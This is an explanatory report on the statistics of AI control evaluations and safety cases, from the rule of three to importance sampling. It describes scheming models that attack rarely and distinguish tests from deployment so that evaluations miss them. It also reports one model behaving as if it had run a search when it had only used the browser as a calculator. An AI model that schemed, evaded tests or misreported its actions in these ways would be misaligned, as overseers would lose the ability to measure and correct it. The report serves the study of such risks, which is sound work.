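# Rare-behavior probability estimates as evidence in AI control evaluations and safety cases

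## What control evaluations and safety cases need to know about rare events

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent harm if the system were hostile. A red team of people or models plays the part of the hostile system and tries to make the safeguards fail. Developers run these tests mainly on language-model agents, which are language models that can use tools to write and run code or act on other computer systems with little supervision. One complete run of the system on one task is an episode. A test may have a few hundred or a few thousand episodes, while deployment may involve millions of uses. Extrapolating from the test to deployment is partly a statistical problem and partly a problem of predicting what an opponent would do, and the two are easy to confuse.

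The results of a control evaluation go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety cases are older than modern AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to their history in safety-critical industries. AI companies have begun to use them, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the processes the company has introduced. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceding that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

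The hostile system in these arguments is usually a scheming model, one that pursues aims its developers would reject and hides this when it expects a test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines such a model as one that has goals different from the intended ones, conceals them, and plans strategically. The definition covers scheming that starts during deployment as well as in training. A developer can run a control evaluation without believing that its model schemes, because it hopes to argue that harm would stay unlikely even if the model did.

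### The three claims of the 2025 sketch

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses an agent internally and wants to show that the agent will not leak sensitive information. The paper's contributors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. In *AI Control Safety Cases*, a 2025 talk about the sketch, Korbak gives the specific claim that the probability of a leak is at most 1%, given the safeguards. He also explains that this kind of argument is useful because AI companies had until then relied, mostly implicitly, on their models' inability to cause serious damage. They ran capability tests and concluded that a model could not do such damage, whatever its goals. Companies can no longer draw that conclusion once models are capable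 of serious damage.

Developers have to derive the 1% from a game between two teams. A blue team builds the safeguards. A red team devises strategies for defeating them and requests tasks that offer a good opportunity to use those strategies. It then prompts the agent or trains it further to create substitutes for the hostile model that will carry out the strategies. The substitutes work through the tasks in a stand-in for the real deployment, with the safeguards running. Developers then extrapolate from how often the red team won to a deployment of the real size.

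For the resulting number to support a safety case, someone has to judge that level of risk tolerable, and the number has to be an upper bound on the real risk. The sketch's argument that it is an upper bound depends on three claims.

1. The red team draws out the model's full ability to do harm. If the substitutes are clumsier than a real scheming model would be, the measured win rate is too low, and running more episodes only yields a more precise version of the wrong number. Balesni and colleagues accordingly ask for a red team that is better at defeating safeguards than the model is.
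2. The safeguards work at least as well in deployment as in the test. The company has to deploy the same safeguards it tested, and they have to keep working. Balesni and colleagues mention human reviewers who lose vigilance after a long quiet stretch, and environments that change after the test is over.
3. Developers extrapolate conservatively from the test to the deployment. Where the data leave room for several estimates, they take one that overstates the risk.

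It is doubtful that a developer could support all three for a very capable model, and Korbak himself thinks a developer could not do so for a superintelligent one. The extrapolation is the part that involves rare-event statistics.

### Why scale matters

Suppose that every use of a system has the same probability *p* of failure, and that the uses are independent. One use passes without failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

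1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a million and *n* is a million, the chance that nothing goes wrong is very close to 1/*e*, or 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. With the same *p*, the risk is 0.1% over a thousand uses and just under 10% over a hundred thousand, and a failure is practically certain over ten million.

The formula can also be used to calculate the per-use probability that a deployment-wide limit allows. If a developer reads Korbak's 1% as the limit for a whole deployment of a million independent uses, the probability of failure per use can be no more than about one in 100 million. At that rate, a developer would have to run a thousand-episode test about 100,000 times to expect a single failure, so one test without failures is little evidence that the probability is that low.

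These are tail probabilities, the probabilities of events too rare to appear in a feasible number of ordinary samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) notes that even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The formula gives such a failure roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the simulation.

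Real systems do not have a single *p*. Some inputs are much more dangerous than others, and Jones and colleagues handle this by giving each input its own elicitation probability, which is the probability that the input produces the unwanted behavior when one samples the model's output once. If the inputs have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

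which is the earlier formula again when all the probabilities are equal. If inputs arrive at random from the natural distribution, the mix of inputs and situations that a system meets in ordinary use, then the average elicitation probability plays the part of *p*.

An average elicitation probability doesn't show how the risk varies across inputs. Suppose every input to one system has an elicitation probability of one in a million, while in a second system one input in 10,000 has a probability of 1% and the rest have a probability of zero. The average is one in a million in both, so ordinary users face the same odds with either. But someone who can choose the inputs could find one that elicits the behavior 1% of the time in the second system, which is 10,000 times the probability of any input in the first.

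Independence is a strong assumption too. Copies of one model share its flaws, so they may fail together. In the extreme case, where either all million uses fail or none do, the chance of any failure stays at one in a million, but the damage would be a million times that of a single failure. The formula also assumes that deployment continues after a failure, whereas a developer who caught an agent committing sabotage would presumably stop.

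### Failure rate, attempt rate and success rate

Even a perfect estimate of *p* can mislead if it is unclear which event *p* refers to. Arguments about AI control involve at least three rates, and people can easily mistake a low value of one for a low value of another.

The failure rate is the share of ordinary uses in which the model does the unwanted thing, for whatever reason. The attempt rate is the share of uses in which the model deliberately tries to cause harm. The success rate is the share of those attempts that get past the safeguards and cause harm. The rate of deliberate harm per use is the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model made an attempt in one use out of 10,000 and the safeguards stopped 99% of attempts. Harm would then follow in one use out of a million, and over a million independent uses the chance of at least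 one harmful event would again be 63%.

Balesni and colleagues give a similar product for a model's whole lifecycle. They write the probability that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome as the probability that the model can scheme, times the probability that it will if it can, times the probability that the outcome follows if it does. They offer this to organize the reasoning and warn that any numbers people now put into it would very likely be miscalibrated. They also consider the science behind the middle term too immature to support a safety case. A control argument addresses the last term and is meant to avoid relying on the middle one.

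Confusing the attempt rate with the success rate leads to bad inferences in both directions. In a hypothetical example from the same report, an agent succeeds in about half of its simulated attempts when no safeguards are in place. That success rate is alarming, but it doesn't show whether the agent would ever try. Conversely, a model that has never misbehaved in ordinary use might succeed half the time once it did try. Multiplying the two rates can also mislead, because a scheming model would choose when to attack. The success rate that matters is the one on the occasions it would choose, which is likely to be higher than the rate on randomly chosen tasks. This is why, as Korbak describes it, the test tasks must present a good opportunity for an attack.

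### Which methods estimate which rate

The failure rate is the easiest of the three to measure, at least when failures are common enough to count. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a not-yet-released model write the next reply. A grading model then counted the misbehavior. Across 60 pairings of a type of misbehavior with a model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on its habit of using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 but occurred at a rate of 35.2. On average, the method did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor,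 although it did better on most of the categories where the rate had really changed.

This is impressive for rates of a few in 100,000, but those rates are a few thousand times higher than one in 100 million. A conservative extrapolation also has to rule out errors like a 21-fold underestimate.

When failures are too rare to count, one remedy is oversampling, which means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in use. This produces more failures to study, but the raw failure rate in the test no longer equals the rate in use. Importance sampling corrects for the difference. The tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution, in which the event is common, and weights each input by a density ratio, which is its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. If a situation makes up one in 10,000 ordinary uses and half of the test, each failure in it counts as 1/5,000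 of a failure. The correction depends on coverage, the extent to which the proposal distribution includes every way the failure can occur. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as an extension of their method, but caution that it would still miss risks that come from a new model's abilities and that old conversations don't elicit.

Other methods estimate different parts of the same tail. Jones and colleagues look across inputs, using the largest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast how large the worst ones will be among many more queries. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) holds the input fixed and estimates the probability of a rare output. A method designed for rare inputs that reliably lead to harm may not help much with common inputs that lead to harm once in a million samples, and vice versa. All of these methods estimate how a given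 model behaves on given inputs, which is a failure rate or part of one.

Control evaluations estimate the success rate per attempt, because the red team's substitute models are designed to try to cause harm. The evaluations don't measure how often an unmodified model would try.

Nobody knows how to measure the attempt rate of a model that is hiding it. Evaluators can stage opportunities for misbehavior and see whether the model takes them, but Balesni and colleagues give several reasons why a scheming model might not. It might suspect a test or decide the opportunity isn't worth the risk. It might also act on only one good opportunity in, say, 10,000. By the formula above, a test with a thousand staged opportunities would catch such a model about 10% of the time, while in a deployment with a million real opportunities there would be around a hundred attempts.

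The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the runs from every conventional evaluation as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. It labeled their replayed conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones, so replay gives a model much less reason to suspect a test. Replay does less to address the other reasons an evaluation might miss scheming. An ordinary chat rarely contains an opportunity that a scheming model would want, and the grader depends heavily on the model's written reasoning to reveal a deceptive intention.

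### Can an ordinary failure rate bound an adversarial risk?

Developers can best estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, but a control safety case has to address risks that come from opponents. This raises the question of whether the ordinary failure rate can put an upper bound on those risks. Jones and colleagues state that their forecasts assume test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and in their work on misuse they consider only adversaries who do not adapt.

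An adaptive attacker, who chooses inputs or timing based on what is known about the system and its tests, breaks the assumption by changing the inputs. In the earlier invented example, one input in 10,000 has a 1% elicitation probability. An attacker who finds those inputs and uses only them makes them 10,000 times more likely than in ordinary use. Each try then has a 1% chance of success, and a hundred independent tries have about a 63% chance of at least one success, even though the system's failure rate in ordinary use is one in a million. An evaluator can still use the ordinary rate to bound the attacker's chance of success, but only if they know how far the attacker can shift the inputs.

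A scheming model poses a different problem because its behavior can change even when the inputs do not. If it behaves one way when it believes it is being tested and another way when it believes the stakes are real, the elicitation probabilities measured in the test do not apply in deployment, and no reweighting of inputs will correct them. To use the ordinary failure rate as a bound on the risk, a developer would need an independent reason to think that the model behaves the same way in both settings.

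## What a test with no failures can show

The best result a control evaluation can give is a clean one, in which the safeguards hold in every episode. A clean result is evidence against a high probability of failure, because a system that failed often would probably have failed during the test. It doesn't show that the probability is zero.

Suppose each of *n* independent trials fails with the same probability *p*. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

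(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Keeping the risk of a failure over a million uses to 1% requires a rate of no more than about one in 100 million, which would take about 300 million clean trials to support.

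As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the classical 95% bound means that if the true rate were worse than the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a view of how likely the different rates were before the test.

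The bound also applies only to the kind of trial the developer ran. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) draw on their experience evaluating AI products at Microsoft. They argue that finding no failures in a finite test is not evidence that there are none, unless the evaluator can justify the population of cases, how they sampled it, and their assumptions about how often users will meet each case. In a control evaluation, 300 episodes without a failure therefore bound only the success rate of attempts like the red team's.

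### How far a clean result should shift the odds

A Bayesian analysis starts from two hypotheses about the system and asks how much the test should shift the odds between them. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which fails at rate *p*ᵤ, with an acceptable one, which fails at the lower rate *p*ₛ. For a clean result in *n* independent trials the likelihood ratio is

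[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence, and smaller ratios favor the acceptable model. AdvBench, a widely used public test set, has 520 harmful prompts. If the unsafe model's failure rate is 0.001 and the acceptable model's is 0.0005, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. The test has so little effect because the unsafe model would pass it 59% of the time.

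For low rates, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is roughly −*n*(*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ). A clean result is therefore weaker evidence when the failures in question are rarer, and the number of trials has to grow in proportion to 1/*p*ᵤ to keep the evidence equally strong. The table gives the number of clean trials that Kaur calculates for several standards of evidence, with the acceptable rate always half the unsafe one. The second column gives the exact values that the rule of three approximates.

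| Unsafe rate | 95% upper bound at this rate | Odds shift by 2 | Odds shift by 10 | Odds shift by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur bases the standard of evidence on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be either before the test, then the test has to shift the odds toward acceptable by a factor of 100 to justify deployment. This takes 915 trials without a failure if the unsafe failure rate is one in 100, but more than 92,000 if it is one in 10,000.

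If a developer can afford only so many trials, there is a rate below which a clean result can't meet the standard. For 100,000 trials and a shift by a factor of two, Kaur puts this boundary at

ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 72,000. The figure assumes independent trials and an acceptable rate that is half the unsafe one. A factor of two is also a lenient standard, and a factor of ten would raise the boundary to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the alternative were a model that never failed, the boundary for a factor of two would drop to about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵. It depends on the grading as well, since a stricter grader who also counts borderline responses will record a higher failure rate, and this might lift a type of harm above the boundary. None of these changes comes close to closing the gap to one in 100 million, which is about 1,400 times lower than Kaur's figure.

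Kaur works for APIsec, a security company, and so has a professional interest in what red-team tests can prove, but the formulas are correct and short enough to check by hand. They also support a more favorable conclusion than critics of safety benchmarks usually reach, because they show that a clean result is strong evidence above the boundary. For example, a clean run on 520 prompts shifts the odds by a factor of almost 14 toward a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%.

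Kaur calculates that, at those same rates, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The arithmetic is right, but as she later acknowledges, a single failure in 520 trials is also evidence for the safer model, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times and one with half that rate two or three times. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a clean result outweighs a sign of danger. With 520 prompts, a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A failure can also matter for reasons unrelated to rates. Palia and colleagues point out that one verified, severe failure may justify a fix even if nobody knows how common it is.

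### Getting more evidence from each trial

The table describes passive tests, in which the evaluator runs a fixed set of prompts and waits for a failure. An evaluator can do better with a procedure that is likely to expose an unsafe model and unlikely to produce a failure in an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio has the same form as before, but the rates are now the procedure's chances of producing a failure in each kind of model. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A passive test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence if the rates were 0.001 and 0.0005. (Oversampling dangerous situations can raise the information per trial for the same reason.)

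A campaign is informative to the extent that its success rates against unsafe and acceptable models differ. If it succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns in a row would be weaker evidence than one clean campaign of the better kind. Developers who report only their red team's success rate against unsafe models therefore leave out half of what a reader needs to interpret a clean result.

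Kaur's percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. To estimate the first, evaluators need a reference model they know is unsafe, so they can see how often the procedure exposes it. A control evaluation might instead use a set of safeguards with a known weakness. The estimate will be too high if the model under test, unlike the reference model, behaves differently when it suspects a test. The second percentage is even harder to estimate, because evaluators would need models they already know are acceptable.

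Even with good estimates, a campaign like this only helps a developer decide which of two kinds of model it has. To work out the failure rate in deployment, which a safety case needs, the developer also has to know how often each kind fails in use.

### The debate over ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software in the early 1990s. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, but the requirement originally excluded software faults. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that it made little sense to exempt software from numerical limits when engineers quantified the rest of the risk. They then asked whether anyone could show that software met such a limit.

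They supposed that a program had run for *t*₀ hours without failing and that the observer had no useful prior beliefs, which they represented by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. The probability that the program runs for a further *t* hours without failing is then

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

So after any period without failures, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is 50%. An observer who wanted even odds of a billion hours without failure would first have to see a billion failure-free hours. By the same formula, after 1,000 test episodes without a failure, an AI system would have only about a 0.1% chance of getting through a million uses without one.

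That last number is too pessimistic to take literally, because treating all failure rates as equally plausible puts a lot of weight on high ones. Littlewood and Strigini call this prior rather unrealistic, and they also tried more optimistic ones. They considered an observer who sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the program has even odds of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting that long before seeing the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

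In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, which has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, about 1.14 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years.

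Some of this pessimism doesn't apply to AI. Butler and Finelli measured testing in hours because flight software responds to inputs in real time, and they accepted that a slow system might be testable if engineers could run the tests much faster than real use. Developers can run many AI episodes in parallel. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that even when simulation lets testers run enough trials, they still have to worry about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the part of the test that recognizes failures can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on the other evidence about it.

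Strigini helped to develop the most constructive reply. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine testing with prior evidence that the software has no relevant faults at all, such as a proof of correctness or a good record for similar products. Suppose an assessor gives a probability *P* to the software being free of faults. If it does have faults, it fails with some unknown probability *q* on each use. After *n* clean tests, the probability of getting through *m* further uses is

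[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n* + *m*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*].

Instead of guessing *q*, the assessor can use the value that gives the worst prediction, which guarantees that the prediction errs on the side of caution. This value is neither very large nor very small, because a large *q* would almost certainly have exposed the faults in testing and faults with a tiny *q* would hardly matter. With *P* at 50%, a clean test as long as the planned use raises the guaranteed probability of getting through that use without a failure to over 80%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this kind of worst-case prediction.

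The method works well when the test is at least as long as the use that follows, but AI developers' tests are shorter than that. With *P* at 90% and 1,000 clean episodes, the formula guarantees only about a 90.1% chance of a million uses without a failure, and almost all of that comes from the prior.

It is also hard to see what would justify a high *P* for a language model. Strigini and Povyakalo have inherently simple software in mind. The closest justification in AI is the argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm, which no longer holds once models become capable of it.

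### Episodes that fail together

These calculations assume that trials are independent. But evaluators often write many episodes from one template or reuse one red-team strategy, and an episode that closely resembles others adds much less evidence than a new one would. The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each cluster of similar trials and *ρ* is the correlation between trials in the same cluster.

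Suppose a hypothetical test has 300 episodes without a failure, in 30 clusters of 10, with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 episodes provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 5.5%, compared with 1% for 300 independent episodes.

Kaur warns that this is only a first approximation, because the design effect comes from a formula for variance, not for the chance of seeing no failures. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure probability varies from cluster to cluster. For the invented test, that model gives a bound of about 3.4%. If all the episodes in a cluster always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 30 independent trials and the bound would be about 10%. The exact bound depends on how the episodes are related, which evaluators seldom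 know, but all these estimates are well above 1%.

Evaluators can also overstate the number of trials by counting the wrong unit. A red-team expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one campaign, not a hundred independent trials. Kaur finds a milder version of this problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

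*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that even a suspicion of dependence between tests can seriously weaken a reliability claim. In the paper's model, a failure can make the next test more likely to fail. In the extreme case all the tests share one outcome, so a clean run of any length gives no more evidence than a single test. In their example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses but has some doubt that the tests are independent. In the worst-case analysis, the assessor's confidence that the system fails at most once in 10,000 uses rises with the first clean tests, but begins to fall if the clean tests go on for long enough.

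A very long run without failures can lower confidence because it fits not only a reliable system but also a test that is too easy or fails to notice failures. In a control evaluation, the red team might be weak, or the grader might miss successful attacks. This drop is in the minimum confidence that the evidence can justify, so an assessor with good independent reasons to trust the test need not become less confident. Confidence also stops falling if the system might be completely free of faults, although it then levels off short of certainty. A few isolated failures followed by many successes can justify more confidence than no failures, because they rule out the possibility that every trial was bound to have the same outcome.

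## From red-team episodes to a long deployment

A developer who can't run millions of episodes can still observe more failures in the ones they run by oversampling dangerous situations. For example, an agent that mostly fixes small bugs and occasionally handles passwords is more likely to leak something while handling passwords. A sensible tester therefore includes far more password tasks than would occur in ordinary use, then reweights the results to match ordinary use.

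### Weighting by frequency in use

The simplest method is to sort tasks into types, which statisticians call strata, and test each type separately. If type *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of ordinary use and fails at a rate *p*ᵢ, the failure rate in ordinary use is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …,

with one term for each type. The shares come from records of use and the failure rates from the test.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a deployment of a million tasks, of which 0.1% are sensitive. The developer runs 300 sensitive episodes and sees three failures, then runs 300 ordinary episodes and sees none. The estimated failure rates are 1% and zero, so the weighted estimate is

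0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.00001,

or 10 failures in the million tasks. A developer who forgot the weights and divided three failures by 600 episodes would have predicted 5,000.

With only three failures observed, the 95% upper bound on the sensitive failure rate is about 2.6%, which would mean 26 failures instead of 10. The ordinary tasks are a much bigger problem. By the rule of three, 300 clean episodes only bound their failure rate at 1%, so the 999,000 ordinary tasks could include about 10,000 failures, a thousand times the estimate.

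The usual standard error does not reflect this. Its square is the sum of *w*ᵢ²*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ over the types, where *n*ᵢ is the number of episodes of each type. Because the developer saw no ordinary failures, the estimated *p* for ordinary tasks is zero, and so is their term in the sum. The estimate of 10 failures with a standard error of about 6 looks reasonable, but it omits the uncertainty about ordinary tasks, which make up 99.9% of the deployment.

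By comparison, a test that drew all 600 episodes at random from ordinary use would probably include one sensitive task or none, and would almost certainly produce no failures. The rule of three would bound the overall failure rate at 0.5%, or 5,000 failures. So if the developer has no other evidence, oversampling sensitive tasks raises the upper bound, because it takes episodes away from the tasks that make up nearly all of the deployment.

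Oversampling therefore helps only if another argument rules out harm in the remaining tasks. In a case about leaks, the argument might be that the agent has no access to secrets when it works on ordinary tasks. To keep ordinary tasks from adding more than another 10 failures, the argument must support a failure rate of at most about one in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 episodes without a failure.

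Survey statisticians divide a fixed number of samples among strata using a rule that the course text *Variance Reduction Methods* traces to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work. Under this rule, each task type should get a number of samples proportional to *w*ᵢ√(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)). In the example, an even split would be best only if ordinary tasks failed about once in 100 million. If they failed once in a million, the rule would assign about 91% of the episodes to them. A developer who concentrates on sensitive tasks is in effect assuming that ordinary tasks are extremely safe.

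The weighting also requires the episodes of each type to resemble tasks of that type in actual use, and tasks of one type can vary widely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful query can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. If a red team writes the 300 sensitive episodes itself, the 1% applies to the red team's mix of sensitive tasks, which may differ from the users' mix.

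### How well developers know the frequencies

An error in a task type's share of use changes the estimated number of failures for that type by the same factor. If sensitive tasks made up 0.5% of use instead of 0.1%, the estimate in the example would be 50 failures instead of 10.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows one way developers obtain such shares. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software, from customers who build on its models. Its model Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Because the sample is so large, random error is only about 0.02 percentage points, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the classification. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from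 reading the sampled data, and they often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

Misclassification matters most for rare types. If 0.1% of actions were irreversible and Claude wrongly flagged 0.7% of the others as irreversible, the measured share would be 0.8%, eight times the true share. Classifying risky actions as ordinary is more dangerous in a safety case, because the developer hardly tests the ordinary type.

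The units also differ, because Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of tool calls, while a control evaluation usually counts tasks. If each task consisted of 100 tool calls and the irreversible ones fell at random, about 55% of tasks would contain at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain tasks, which would make the share lower, but the 0.8% alone is not enough to calculate how much lower.

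Frequencies also change after the developer measures them. Williams and colleagues estimated how much this affected their forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehavior. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations users had held with its predecessor, and later to conversations from its own deployment. The model and the test environment were the same in both runs, so any difference came from the change in conversations. Without flaws in the test environment, the largest forecasting error would have been about 2.5-fold. The 21-fold underestimate for browser misuse was therefore mostly due to differences between the test environment and the real product. When the researchers replaced recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

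A developer could allow for errors of this size by multiplying the estimate by about three. But these results come from ordinary chat over a few successive releases. If a new ability creates types of task that are absent from the old records, the formula gives them a weight of zero, so they add nothing to the estimate even after it is multiplied.

### Importance sampling and coverage

Importance sampling is more general than stratified weighting, which gives every task of one type the same weight, because it can give each input its own weight. According to *Variance Reduction Methods*, Herman Kahn developed it at the RAND Corporation between 1949 and 1951 for nuclear shielding calculations, because plain simulation needed billions of particles to estimate how often a particle got through the shield.

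The tester draws *n* inputs from a proposal distribution *Q* and records *C* = 1 for each failure and *C* = 0 otherwise. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in ordinary use, the estimate is

*p̂* = (*W*₁*C*₁ + *W*₂*C*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*C*ₙ)/*n*, where *W*ₜ = *P*(*x*ₜ)/*Q*(*x*ₜ).

In the earlier example, half the test consists of sensitive tasks. Each sensitive episode has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Three sensitive failures in 600 episodes give 3 × 0.002/600 = 0.00001, as before.

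The large weight on ordinary episodes makes the estimate unstable, since a single ordinary failure would have added about 3,300 to the predicted 10. Suppose ordinary tasks really fail once in 10,000, so the deployment would have about 110 failures in all. In 97% of tests, the 300 ordinary episodes would contain no failure and the estimate would be around 10. In the other 3% it would be over 3,000. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests would be the correct 110. But a developer runs the test once and will very probably get an answer about 11 times too low.

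The variance of the estimate shows when importance sampling is worth using. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation, gives an identity from which it follows that

Var(*p̂*) = (*p* × *W̄* − *p*²)/*n*,

where *W̄* is the average weight of the failures that would occur in ordinary use. In plain random sampling every weight is 1, and Owen calculates that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within a standard error of 10% would take about 100 billion samples. Importance sampling divides the variance by roughly 1/*W̄*. If every failure in the example occurred on a sensitive task, *W̄* would be 0.002 and the variance would fall about 500-fold. If just 1% of the failures occurred on ordinary tasks, the improvement would shrink to about 45-fold, and if half of them did, there would be none.

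The best proposal distribution draws each input with probability proportional to its probability in deployment times the square root of its failure probability. Testers would already need to know the failure probabilities to construct it exactly, so in practice they have to guess which inputs are dangerous.

A poorly chosen proposal distribution can ruin the estimate. The coverage condition requires *Q*(*x*) to be greater than zero for every input that can occur in use and lead to failure. If the proposal leaves out a region where failures occur, the estimate converges to the probability of failure outside that region as samples accumulate, which is too low. Even a proposal that satisfies the condition can perform very badly if it rarely samples some region, because the few samples from there have enormous weights, and the variance can be infinite.

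Some of these problems are visible in the data, as in an example from Owen's lectures. A ten-step software project takes about 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70. Owen first made every step four times longer on average. One of the 10,000 samples had 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, was only 4.9. He then lengthened only the four steps whose delays hold up the whole project and used 200,000 samples. The estimated probability was about 3.2 in 100,000, with a variance about 1,200 times smaller than that of plain sampling.

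A region that the samples never reach leaves no such trace. In another of Owen's examples, the rare event is that at least one of two random numbers exceeds 6. An adaptive method, which adjusts its proposal distribution after each round of samples, moved toward cases where one of the numbers was large and missed cases where the other was. Its estimate was about half the true value, and its samples would have shown no sign of the error.

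Testers can prevent extreme weights by mixing some ordinary use into the proposal distribution, which statisticians call defensive sampling. If a tenth of the samples come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 10. This cap keeps the variance finite, but the ordinary tenth may still be too small to contain a failure. The 300 ordinary episodes in the example already serve as a defensive component, yet they are consistent with 10,000 failures.

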